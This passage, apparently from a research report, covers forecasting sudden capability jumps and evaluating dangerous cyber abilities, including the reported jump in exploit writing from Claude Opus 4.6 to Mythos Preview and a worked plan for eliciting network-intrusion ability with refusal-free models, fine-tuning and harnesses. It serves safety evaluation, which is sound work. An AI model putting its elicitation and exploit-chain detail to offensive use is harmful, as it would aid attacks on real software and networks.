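Training starts from random weights and usually presents the data in random order. A number called the random seed fixes both, and developers normally train a large model with only one seed. If training can succeed or fail depending on the seed, a series of single runs at increasing scale will show a jump at the scale of the first successful run.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested this with small Transformers that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies of each size with different random seeds. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average score and the share of successful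 copies rose much more gradually.

The two groups appeared abruptly when the networks reached three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for learning the method. Most copies at that size still failed, so a developer who trained one model per size would probably have placed the threshold too high. For example, if 10% of copies succeed, a developer must train 29 to have a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same calculation as for repeated sampling.

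The two groups were also still visible when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They then tested real language models. Pretraining many large models was too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

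| MMLU share of the training data | Result for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most copies near 0% |
| 10% | Two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All copies around or above 25% |

Guessing among four letters gives a score of 25%, so the successful copies had first learned to answer with a letter at all. Every copy of the larger model with a 10% share reached that level. In the smaller model, the copies' losses on the MMLU answers also split into separate groups, but their general training losses did not. An evaluator who watched only the general loss could not have told which copies had succeeded.

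These experiments may overstate how much luck matters in ordinary pretraining. Barez and colleagues cite research in which abilities and internal features appeared at largely the same times across seeds. Differences in experimental design could explain the discrepancy. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks with competing solutions, such as a sentence-forming task that a network could solve by either of two grammatical rules. In the MMLU experiment, they also used close to the smallest amount of relevant data that made success possible, and a larger model or a larger share of MMLU questions brought every copy to about the guessing level or above. On the sentence-forming task, however, more capacity and better data did not remove the split. Six-layer networks fell into two groups although three-layer ones had not, and some copies still learned the wrong rule when some training sentences favoured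 the right rule and none favoured the wrong one. Nobody has trained enough copies of a frontier model to know how many of its abilities are still in the uncertain range.

### Grokking and hidden progress

The term grokking, mentioned earlier with the Manufactoria puzzles, originally described delayed generalisation in small networks. The network quickly memorises its training examples and scores almost perfectly on them, but it fails on new examples for a long time. Then its score on new examples rises abruptly. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed third number. The Manufactoria case differs because the model had no answers to memorise.

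The network often changes internally during the long plateau. Researchers who have worked out how a finished network does the sum can look for parts of that method in earlier checkpoints. These checks are called progress measures, and in grokking they tend to show the method building up gradually while the test score stays flat. Park and colleagues contrast this with their own results, in which the ability appeared suddenly even when they measured it inside the model.

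Progress inside a network does not guarantee a jump in performance. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested progress measures as alarms on 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and others on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In one set of modular arithmetic runs, no measure could keep false alarms at or below 5%. Some networks in that set that had the internal structure but never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jumps.

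The MNIST runs gave better results at first. An alarm that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalisation. Howe then tested it on runs where a change to the training recipe had altered the usual relation between the timing of the jump and the overall size of the weights. The alarm failed because the change disturbed the signals that had prevented false alarms. A direct probe of the network's internal representations still worked, and adding a range for the weight size, taken from earlier studies of the mechanism, gave 12,400 steps of warning with no missed jumps.

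Howe also tried a probe that used neither labels nor knowledge of the mechanism. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a follow-up test it raised alarms on runs that never generalised. It had largely been detecting the intervention. These networks were trained repeatedly on small, fixed sets of examples, whereas a language model is pretrained on a huge and varied body of text. Long memorisation followed by a jump may therefore be less common in language model pretraining.

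### Fine-tuning small models to forecast larger ones

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to forecast sudden jumps in performance without a theory of what happens inside the model. The paper found that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump appear at a smaller scale, and that using more examples makes it appear at a smaller scale still. If an evaluator measures how the jump moves as the number of examples shrinks, extrapolating to zero examples should give the scale at which the jump will happen without fine-tuning.

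They describe scale by the pretraining loss L, which predicts a model's scores better than its size does. The score on a task is a flat line followed by a slope:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the later improvement, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning on D examples moves E according to

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C come from fitting the curve to many fine-tuning runs. To forecast the score without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

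Suppose, as an invented example with α = 1, that improvement begins at a loss of 2.3 with fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, 2.2 with 800, and 2.1 with 100. Each eightfold cut in the number of examples lowers the loss at which improvement begins by 0.1, so the forecast for a prompt with six examples is about 1.96. The developer can then use its scaling curve to find how much training would reach that loss.

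Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, which scored near chance on four benchmarks. They checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, and all four were within 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) of the true starting point. The researchers then removed the later checkpoints to find out how early the forecast would have worked.

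| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Forecasting across a fourfold increase in compute is useful, but a developer whose next model takes ten times the compute would exceed that in one step. Forecasts also became unreliable over a short range. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly missed the tolerance although another that used less compute had succeeded. Snell and colleagues cite successful OpenAI forecasts based on models with 1,000 times less compute, but those concerned abilities that were already improving.

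APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, was a harder case. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems in one attempt. A curve fitted with the same method put the start of improvement at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. No one can check this prediction, because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability already latent in the small model or speeds up a change that further pretraining would cause anyway. One way to investigate would be to count the bits that each checkpoint takes in during fine-tuning. A forecast can succeed in either case, since it relies only on the trend continuing. The trend may not hold for models with a different architecture or training method, or for tasks that combine many skills, where Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to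 be less effective.

### Forecasting a single training run

Fine-tuning predicts the scale at which a typical model will improve, while Howe's second set of experiments tried to predict the training step at which a particular model would learn induction, a simple form of copying. If a text contains the name "Anna Petrova", a model with this ability predicts "Petrova" the next time it reads "Anna". Transformers usually learn this abruptly, and researchers know a good deal about how. An attention head in an early layer first learns to record which token came just before each position. A head in a later layer then uses that record to find the earlier "Anna" and copy what followed it.

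The record of previous tokens is therefore a precursor, a part that has to form first. Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and raised an alarm when the precursor's score reached 0.10. The models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In the median run, the alarm came 975 steps before that, about 15% of the way through training, and the alarms came in almost the same order as the jumps. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the jump had already begun.

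To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction. Ten of them trained on text without repetition, so copying brought no benefit. The precursor never formed in these runs and raised no false alarms. Howe then designed a second language to provoke false alarms, in which knowing the previous token helps with ordinary prediction. The precursor formed in this language whether or not the model could learn induction, so it raised a false alarm in all 10 runs where the model could not. A combined signal, which required both the precursor and early signs of copying in the model's output, raised no false alarms in either language. In the second language, it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

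Ten runs without a false alarm are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Howe counts 33 blocked runs with no false alarm from the appropriate signal, which lowers the limit to about 9% if they are treated as a single sample. The exact figure matters less than the failure of a monitor that had passed every test in the first language but failed every test in the second, because a part that the ability needed also had another use.

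Halving either the learning rate or the number of examples per step also more than doubled the gap between alarm and jump. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the jump. Multiplying the alarm step by 1.19 therefore forecasts the jump. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 points to a jump at about step 5,950. This rule gave a correct range for all five new models trained with a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used.

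Howe ran the main experiments alone on one consumer graphics card, testing one ability in two-layer models. He wrote down his predictions before each test, but kept the record in his own repository. Public language models with up to a billion parameters provide some support. In the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, the precursor formed before the ability. An OLMo-2 checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had the precursor but not the ability, and the next checkpoint, at 21 billion, had both. These models can't show whether the forecast works for individual runs, because each configuration has only one run.

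Three obstacles make this method hard to apply to a frontier model. Nobody knows the precursor of most abilities that worry safety researchers. Developers train one frontier model at a time and have no blocked copies on which to measure false alarms. The training recipe also changes between models, and the gap law shows that a fixed number of steps fails when the recipe changes. Howe suggests that developers build a library of smaller models that can't learn a given ability, including traps. They could do this now for any ability whose training data they can identify and remove.

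### What each signal requires

Researchers can use the precursor alarm and the progress measures in grokking only after they have worked out how a finished model performs the task, because they have to know which parts of the mechanism to look for in an unfinished one. This makes both methods hard to use for a new ability, since the first model to show it is usually the one researchers would have to study. A precursor found in one model could still help forecast the same ability in later models, or in a run restarted with a different training recipe.

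Fine-tuning needs only checkpoints, examples of the task and a way to score the answers. It is the better choice when evaluators can describe an ability, such as solving a certain kind of programming problem, but can't explain how the model does it. Steering and exaggerated instructions also don't require that explanation, but they need a direction that represents the right concept, and they work only after the ability has formed.

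Signals from the training run alone have given the least reliable warnings. The general training loss tracked the jump too closely to be useful in advance, and the probe without labels registered an intervention as progress. None of these methods works for an ability that nobody has thought to test, because even fine-tuning requires examples.

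## A real jump: exploit writing from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview

Most of the sudden gains that researchers can explain in detail happened in small networks or on artificial tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a sudden gain in a frontier model's ability to write exploits, which is a dangerous skill. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw to make the software do something its makers never intended, such as run an attacker's code. Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding vulnerabilities but hardly ever managed to exploit them. Claude Mythos Preview exploited them so often that Anthropic did not release it generally and gave access only to partners that would use it for defence.

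### The Firefox test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test built from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, fixed the underlying flaws in version 148. The test ran five trials from each of 50 crash categories, for a total of 250. In each trial, the model had to choose a promising crash and develop it into an exploit that copied a secret to another directory, which requires running code of the attacker's choice. A full success scored 1, a crash that the model could control scored 0.5, and no progress scored 0. Anthropic left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences, so a full success would not by itself have compromised a real user.

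The card shows the percentages only in charts, but *Firefox 147*, a web page that summarises this part of the card, lists them, including those for Claude Sonnet 4.6, another earlier model. It also lists the results of a second version of the test, in which Anthropic removed the two bugs behind almost every successful run.

| Version of the test | Result | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
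|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | Full success | About 0% | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| All bugs | Partial or full success | 4.4% | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Two bugs removed | Full success | 0.8% | About 0% | 4.4% |
| Two bugs removed | Partial or full success | 12.0% | 7.6% | 85.2% |

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 working exploits and 29 partial successes for Mythos Preview. These counts match the percentages, since 181 is 72.4% of 250 and the combined total of 210 is 84.0%. For Opus 4.6, 0.8% of 250 is two successes.

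The size of the jump depends heavily on the two bugs. Without them, Mythos Preview still gained some control in 85.2% of trials but completed an exploit in only 4.4%, while Opus 4.6 would have scored about 0%. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview reliably recognised the most exploitable bugs and could use four different ones, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and only unreliably. Mythos Preview could therefore use four times as many bugs, but it had 90 times as many full successes.

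When the two bugs were removed, Sonnet 4.6's rate of partial or full success rose from 4.4% to 12.0%. That rise probably isn't chance, though the difference in full successes alone could easily be. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet recognised the two bugs as good candidates, spent its effort on them and failed, whereas without them it explored the others more thoroughly. A promising but too difficult option can therefore make a model look weaker than it is.

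### Two other tests from April

Carlini and colleagues also ran the models once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 in about 100, and each had a single crash at level 3. Mythos Preview had 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

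The number of crashes at the bottom of the scale at least doubled, while the number of results at the top, level 5, rose from zero to ten. Mythos Preview had about as many results at level 5 as at the two levels below it, if not more, which suggests that runs that got past level 2 often reached level 5. Successes at the later levels seem to be correlated, so multiplying separate success rates would have given too low a forecast. Level 5 results were still rare, at one in 700 entry points, and a test on only 500 entry points would have had about an even chance of finding none.

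CyberGym shows a much smaller change. In this benchmark, a model gets a description of a known vulnerability in an open-source project and has to reproduce it. With one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83. *Section 3*, a companion to the Firefox summary, gives 0.51 for the earlier Opus 4.5, so the score rose by 0.16 from each model to the next. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved every challenge that Anthropic used from Cybench, an older set of security puzzles, so that benchmark could not show a difference between them.

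### What the results of Opus 4.6 showed

Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of 250 trials, so the ability was present but rare. By the same kind of calculation as for a run of failures, that result is consistent with a true average success rate between about 0.1% and 2.9%. At 0.8%, a tester would have needed about 375 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The ability was therefore latent in Opus 4.6 on a budget of several hundred attempts. For the other bugs, it was absent or nearly absent on that budget.

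Partial credit gave a clearer signal, because it showed that Opus 4.6 had gained some control in 38 of 250 trials. Its average grade was 0.08, and Mythos Preview's was 0.78. Counting wrong digits had turned GPT-3's jump in arithmetic into a smooth improvement, but here the graded score still rises about tenfold.

Neither signal indicated how large the jump would be or when it would come. Carlini and colleagues recall that in March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. That was accurate for Opus 4.6 but already out of date as a guide to what Anthropic's models could do, because its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

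### How much more reliable each step would have to be

Suppose that writing an exploit took five independent, equally difficult steps. A 0.8% success rate for the whole chain would then mean about 38% per step, and 72.4% would mean about 94%. The improvement looks less extraordinary per step, but the error rate per step still falls from 62% to 6%. The change is still abrupt if the task is divided into 20 steps, with the success rate per step rising from 79% to 98% and the error rate falling about thirteenfold.

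This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured five such steps. Real exploits need different numbers of steps, some far harder than others, and a model can retry a failed step within one trial. The successes also depended on the starting material, since almost all of them used the same two bugs.

If we assume that every full success first passes through partial control, we can divide the published grades into two stages: gaining control and turning it into a full success. Opus 4.6 gained control in 15% of trials and turned 5% of those cases (2 of 38) into a full success. Mythos Preview gained control in 84% of trials and completed 86% of those cases (181 of 210). Both stages improved greatly, and the second improved more. But with the two bugs removed, Mythos Preview completed only about 5% of the cases where it gained control, the same share as Opus 4.6 on the full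 set. The success rate of the second stage depends on the bugs, so a tester who had measured it on one set could not have used it to forecast results on another.

### An untrained skill

Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the gain to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities.

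This account fits the idea that a long chain of steps starts to succeed when each step becomes more reliable, but outsiders can't verify it because Anthropic hasn't published the training recipe. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out indirect practice. Training on ordinary programming tasks could reward careful debugging and reading of unfamiliar code, which exploit writing needs too. The statement doesn't separate the effects of more pretraining from those of more reinforcement learning either.

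In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model not specifically trained for security tasks. Opus 5 improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was much worse at exploiting them than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, it had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5 on the Firefox test, but its number of full successes was only about halfway between those of Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and Mythos 5. General improvement therefore doesn't raise every part of the skill at the same speed, and two models with similar numbers of partial successes can differ widely in how often they fully succeed.

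### Harder tests in May

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two newer benchmarks and an updated version of a third.

ExploitBench consists of 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It checks 16 intermediate abilities automatically and groups them into five levels. Each model had three trials per vulnerability under each of two sets of prompts. Mythos Preview reached the top level, running code of its choice, on 21 of the 41. No other model did so with the same harness, though one did on two vulnerabilities with a proprietary harness. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's developers checked the results.

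The lower levels are more informative about warning signs. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress inside the protected area where the engine keeps a web page's data. Getting out of that area was the next "capability cliff", and only Mythos Preview did it reliably. Opus 4.6's progress came before the jump, but nobody could use ExploitBench as a warning because it did not exist yet. Reaching one level also doesn't indicate how soon a model will reach the next.

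ExploitGym is larger, with 898 patched vulnerabilities in many open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each model had two hours per task, with some security protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended vulnerability on 157 tasks (17.5%) and Opus 4.6 on 15 (1.7%). Including successes through other vulnerabilities, the totals are 226 and 36. These results confirm, on a much broader set of flaws, that Opus 4.6 could already write exploits but rarely succeeded. Successes with the intended vulnerability rose about tenfold, far less than in the Firefox test, where two unusually exploitable bugs dominated the results.

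On SCONE-bench, models try to steal simulated money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold funds on a blockchain. The updated version has 12 contracts whose flaws became public after the models' training data ended. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all of them and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues found that the total for successive Anthropic models since Opus 4.5 has doubled about every 0.7 months, compared with 1.1 months before, and Mythos Preview continues this trend. But with only 12 contracts, one that holds a lot of money can change the total considerably.

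### The dispute over whether the model was on trend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had early access to Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The evaluation included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. The average number of steps completed rose more moderately, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview.

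A month later, AISI compared the model with a trend in time horizons, the measure that METR uses, but for security tasks and at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, but that it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could not measure how far it exceeded the trends.

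Sceptics argued that the model was nothing special. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* judged it tied with GPT-5.5 on all of AISI's evaluations. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and said smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains part of the disagreement. Some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. AISI later tested the newer version, which finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. With only ten attempts each, differences of this size could be due to chance.

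Epoch AI's better evidence is an index of about 15 security benchmarks. On this index, Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). A forecaster following the trend would have expected a model as strong as Mythos Preview around November 2026. Even a perfect forecast of the index would not have predicted the 72.4% on Firefox, because the index doesn't translate into a score on a particular test.

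The index mostly measures exploit writing, and Epoch AI considers the sceptics' case stronger on finding vulnerabilities. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used library, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. Major organisations reported far more serious vulnerabilities after the launch, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search. More attempts with an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

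Anthropic's general capability index, which combines hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, also bends upwards at Mythos Preview. The recent pace of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier pace, depending on where the researchers split the two periods. The margins of error are wide because few of the benchmarks are hard enough for the model. Anthropic attributes the bend to advances by its human researchers but withholds the details, so outsiders could not have used those advances to forecast the jump.

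Results from later models give some support to the idea that the jump was isolated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, reports that the model is far ahead of Opus 4.8 on exploit development but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Two months of progress at the spring's pace would probably have produced a larger gap between the two Mythos models, unless the tests were again too easy to show it.

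## What an assessment should test and what its results can rule out

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two working Firefox exploits in 250 trials, so a tester could have found that ability by repeated sampling alone. Repeated sampling would not have found a skill that needed a better harness or more training. The table lists what a tester can look for in the present model, and how, for each of the six routes.

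| Route | Signal in the present model | Test | Cost | Does it give timing? | How a tester can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | A success rate above zero | Many attempts, or the probability of a known answer | Low for common successes, about 3/p attempts for a rate of p | Yes, if the developer knows how many attempts users will make | Sampling |
| Short fine-tuning | A loss that falls steeply over the first few examples | A short fine-tune on good examples | Low | No, it depends on when somebody supplies the examples | Trial of the route |
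| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Occasional successes, or partial scores that differ between answers | Sampling, then a small training run | Low for sampling, high for the run | Very little, apart from rising success counts during the run | Sampling if the model sometimes succeeds, otherwise a trial |
| Composition | Success on single steps and on a few short combinations | Each step from a prepared state, plus some combinations | Moderate, mostly for preparing the states | The step accuracy at which the jump comes, but not the date | Sampling if the model can combine steps, otherwise a trial |
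| Tools and harnesses | Success when somebody supplies the missing tool's output | The best existing harness, and a person imitating missing tools | Moderate | No, it depends on when somebody builds the tool | Trial for existing tools; future tools do not exist yet |
| Further pretraining | A jump that comes earlier after fine-tuning, or a known precursor inside the model | Fine-tuning several checkpoints | High | Roughly, over two to four times the training compute | Forecast only; the larger model does not exist yet |

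Testing cannot close the gap in the last two rows, because nobody can test next year's harness or model. RL has a smaller gap of the same kind, since somebody may invent a better training recipe.

### The tests in order of cost

Assessors should run the tests that need the fewest resources first, because one confirmed success shows that an ability is latent given the resources used so far. Each later test should start from the best version of the model found so far. If fine-tuning triples the success rate at one step of a task and a better harness triples it at another, using both multiplies the chance of completing the task by about nine. Testing each change separately on the original model would show only a threefold gain each time.

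Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a practice network without human help. The model must pass four milestones: find a flaw, write a working exploit for it, gain administrator rights, and copy a protected file. The developer plans to sell access to the model, including fine-tuning. It expects that a determined user might make 1,000 attempts, and it wants that user's chance of success to be at most 5%.

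This requires a success rate below about 0.005% per attempt. Showing that by sampling alone would take about 60,000 failures, because covering k future attempts at a total risk of r takes about 3k/r failures. That is far too many for a task that lasts an hour, so the tester uses the early tests mainly to find out where the model gets stuck. The invented results for whole attempts are as follows.

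| Version tested | Attempts | Found a flaw | Wrote a working exploit | Gained administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 300 | 180 | 9 | 0 |
| After a short fine-tune | 300 | 180 | 36 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, in the best harness | 100 | 60 | 24 | 0 |

The tester uses a version of the model without trained refusals, because a refusal would otherwise count as a failure. Anthropic used such a version, which it calls "helpful only", for some of its tests of Mythos Preview. The tester also spreads the first 300 attempts over 30 wordings of the instructions, ten attempts each, since a change of wording can change the success rate by orders of magnitude. If none succeeds, the average success rate over all the wordings is at most 1%, at 95% confidence. A single wording could still work up to 26% of the time, because ten attempts are too few to rule that out.

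Partial credit can be scored from the same 300 runs. Most runs found a flaw, but only nine produced an exploit and so reached the third milestone. Nine failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 28% at that milestone. The 300 failures are therefore mostly evidence about exploit writing and hardly test the last two milestones.

Next, the tester fine-tunes the model on 100 worked solutions for other practice networks and records the loss on each one before the model learns from it. Suppose the loss levels off after about ten examples, and the excess description length is 60 bits, counting only the commands and not the answer format. The model now turns 20% of the flaws it finds into exploits, up from 5%. Because it needed so few bits, it could probably already write such exploits. Either way, an outsider could get the same gain with about ten examples, so the tester uses the fine-tuned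 version for the remaining tests. If the loss were still falling at the hundredth example, the fine-tuning would be incomplete, and a later failure would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The harness test adds memory, code execution and, because the model has no search tool, a person who looks up any documentation the model requests. The exploit rate doubles again, but no run gains administrator rights.

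The tester then tests each milestone separately to find what is holding the model back. In 50 tries at each milestone from prepared states, the model passes the first 30 times, the second 20 times, the third never and the fourth 48 times. The first two rates multiply to 24%, which matches the 24 exploits in 100 whole attempts, so the model seems to have no extra trouble combining those two steps. The third milestone is the obstacle, so the tester makes 300 fresh tries at it, and all fail. These failures limit the success rate at the third milestone to 1%, and the success rate on the whole task can't be higher than that. The 50 earlier failures don't count towards the limit, because they were the reason for choosing this milestone. Getting 300 tries at the third milestone from whole attempts would have taken about 1,250 attempts.

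The test that takes the most compute is a small RL run. The reward first gives one point per milestone passed and later switches to pass or fail, the order that worked for Sun and colleagues on the Manufactoria puzzles. Their model's success rate stayed low for hundreds of steps before it jumped, so the tester plans 1,000 steps and plots the successes on a logarithmic scale. In this example, the model improves on the first two milestones but never passes the third.

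The tester has to write the stopping rule before the first attempt. If a person confirms a full success, the assessment ends with the finding that the ability is latent on the budget used so far. Otherwise, every planned test runs to its end. If a test's results are still improving at that point, the tester extends it once by the same length. If they are still improving after that, the tester reports the question as unresolved, and the developer should prepare for the ability as if the test had found it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that anyone who chooses the number of tests or the rule for passing after seeing results has to recalculate the confidence level. The tester also can't add together failures from different versions of the model, so the 300 failures before fine-tuning put no limit on what the fine-tuned version can do.

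### How to word a negative result

The tester in this example could report the following.

Testers saw no complete success on the practice-network task in 300 attempts with ordinary prompts, 300 after fine-tuning on 100 worked solutions, and 100 with the fine-tuned version in the best harness available in June. That version then failed 300 fresh tries at the third milestone, so its success rate there is at most 1% per try, at 95% confidence. This limit assumes that the model would do no better from a state it had reached by itself. A 1,000-step RL run with graded reward also produced no success at that milestone. On this evidence, a user who makes up to five tries at the milestone has at most a 5% chance of passing it. The result does not cover more tries, better harnesses, other training recipes or later versions of the model.

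This is much weaker than "the model cannot break into the network", and falls far short of the 1,000 attempts the developer wanted to cover. The developer can limit how often users may try, for example by closing accounts that make repeated attempts. It can also ask the tester to divide the third milestone into two smaller steps. If the model failed 300 times at each step, the upper limit on its chance of passing both in a row would be about 0.0025%, and the risk over 1,000 attempts would be at most about 2.5%. This holds only if a failure sends the user back to the beginning.

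Several kinds of change void all or part of the result.

| Change | What no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Users make more attempts | The 5% risk, though the 1% limit per try still holds | Only the calculation |
| Somebody publishes a better harness or tool | The harness and milestone results | Both tests, with the new harness |
| Somebody publishes worked solutions or a better training recipe | The fine-tuning and RL results | Both trials, then the milestone tests on the best version |
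| The developer releases the weights | The assumption about how much training outsiders can do | Longer fine-tuning and RL runs |
| The developer trains the model further | Everything | All the tests, cheapest first |

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. This wording was honest, but readers could not tell from it how hard the company had looked or how high a success rate remained possible. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later, that Astra did meet the threshold "with the right tools and access". That phrase specifies part of a budget, which makes the positive finding more precise than the earlier negative one.

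### Present practice

METR's guidelines for eliciting what an agent can do have the tester start with basic elicitation and then judge which of the remaining failures would be easy to fix. METR hopes that a small, experienced team can do this within a month, and presents the guidelines as a compromise between safety and cost. Like the milestone tests, sorting failures this way directs effort to the obstacles that matter, but it depends on the tester's judgment of what is easy to fix, which a trial can show to be wrong. METR has also outlined research that could show how large a safety margin to add for later improvements to an agent, but the outline doesn't give a figure.

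The UK's AI Security Institute reports how many attempts it made, so readers can work out which success rates its results rule out. If ten attempts at a simulated attack all failed, the result would rule out only success rates above 26%.

Developers set their own rules in safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the October 2024 entry of the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting and best-of-N, which means sampling several answers and keeping the best. It considered it a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. But a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, commenting on the online post *Anthropic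 rewrote its RSP*, wrote that the underestimate had been significant, though the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push them over. A reader of the official wording could easily have concluded that the tests were thorough.

The first version of the policy also called for tests with a safety margin of six times the effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In the same 2024 entry, Anthropic reported that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish this margin, because its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions and judged the risk minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. None of the fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues reached a factor of six, which confirms the difficulty. The 2024 policy had Anthropic check whether six months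 had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since the last full assessment. On three of their four benchmarks, the forecasts by Snell and colleagues would not have reached a factor of four either.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Since February 2026 Anthropic has instead published regular Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. When it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must explain how the new model changes the analysis of risk. This requirement no longer depends on a fixed multiple of compute, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly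 with scale". The company therefore no longer assumes, as it did in its 2024 judgment, that capabilities change smoothly.

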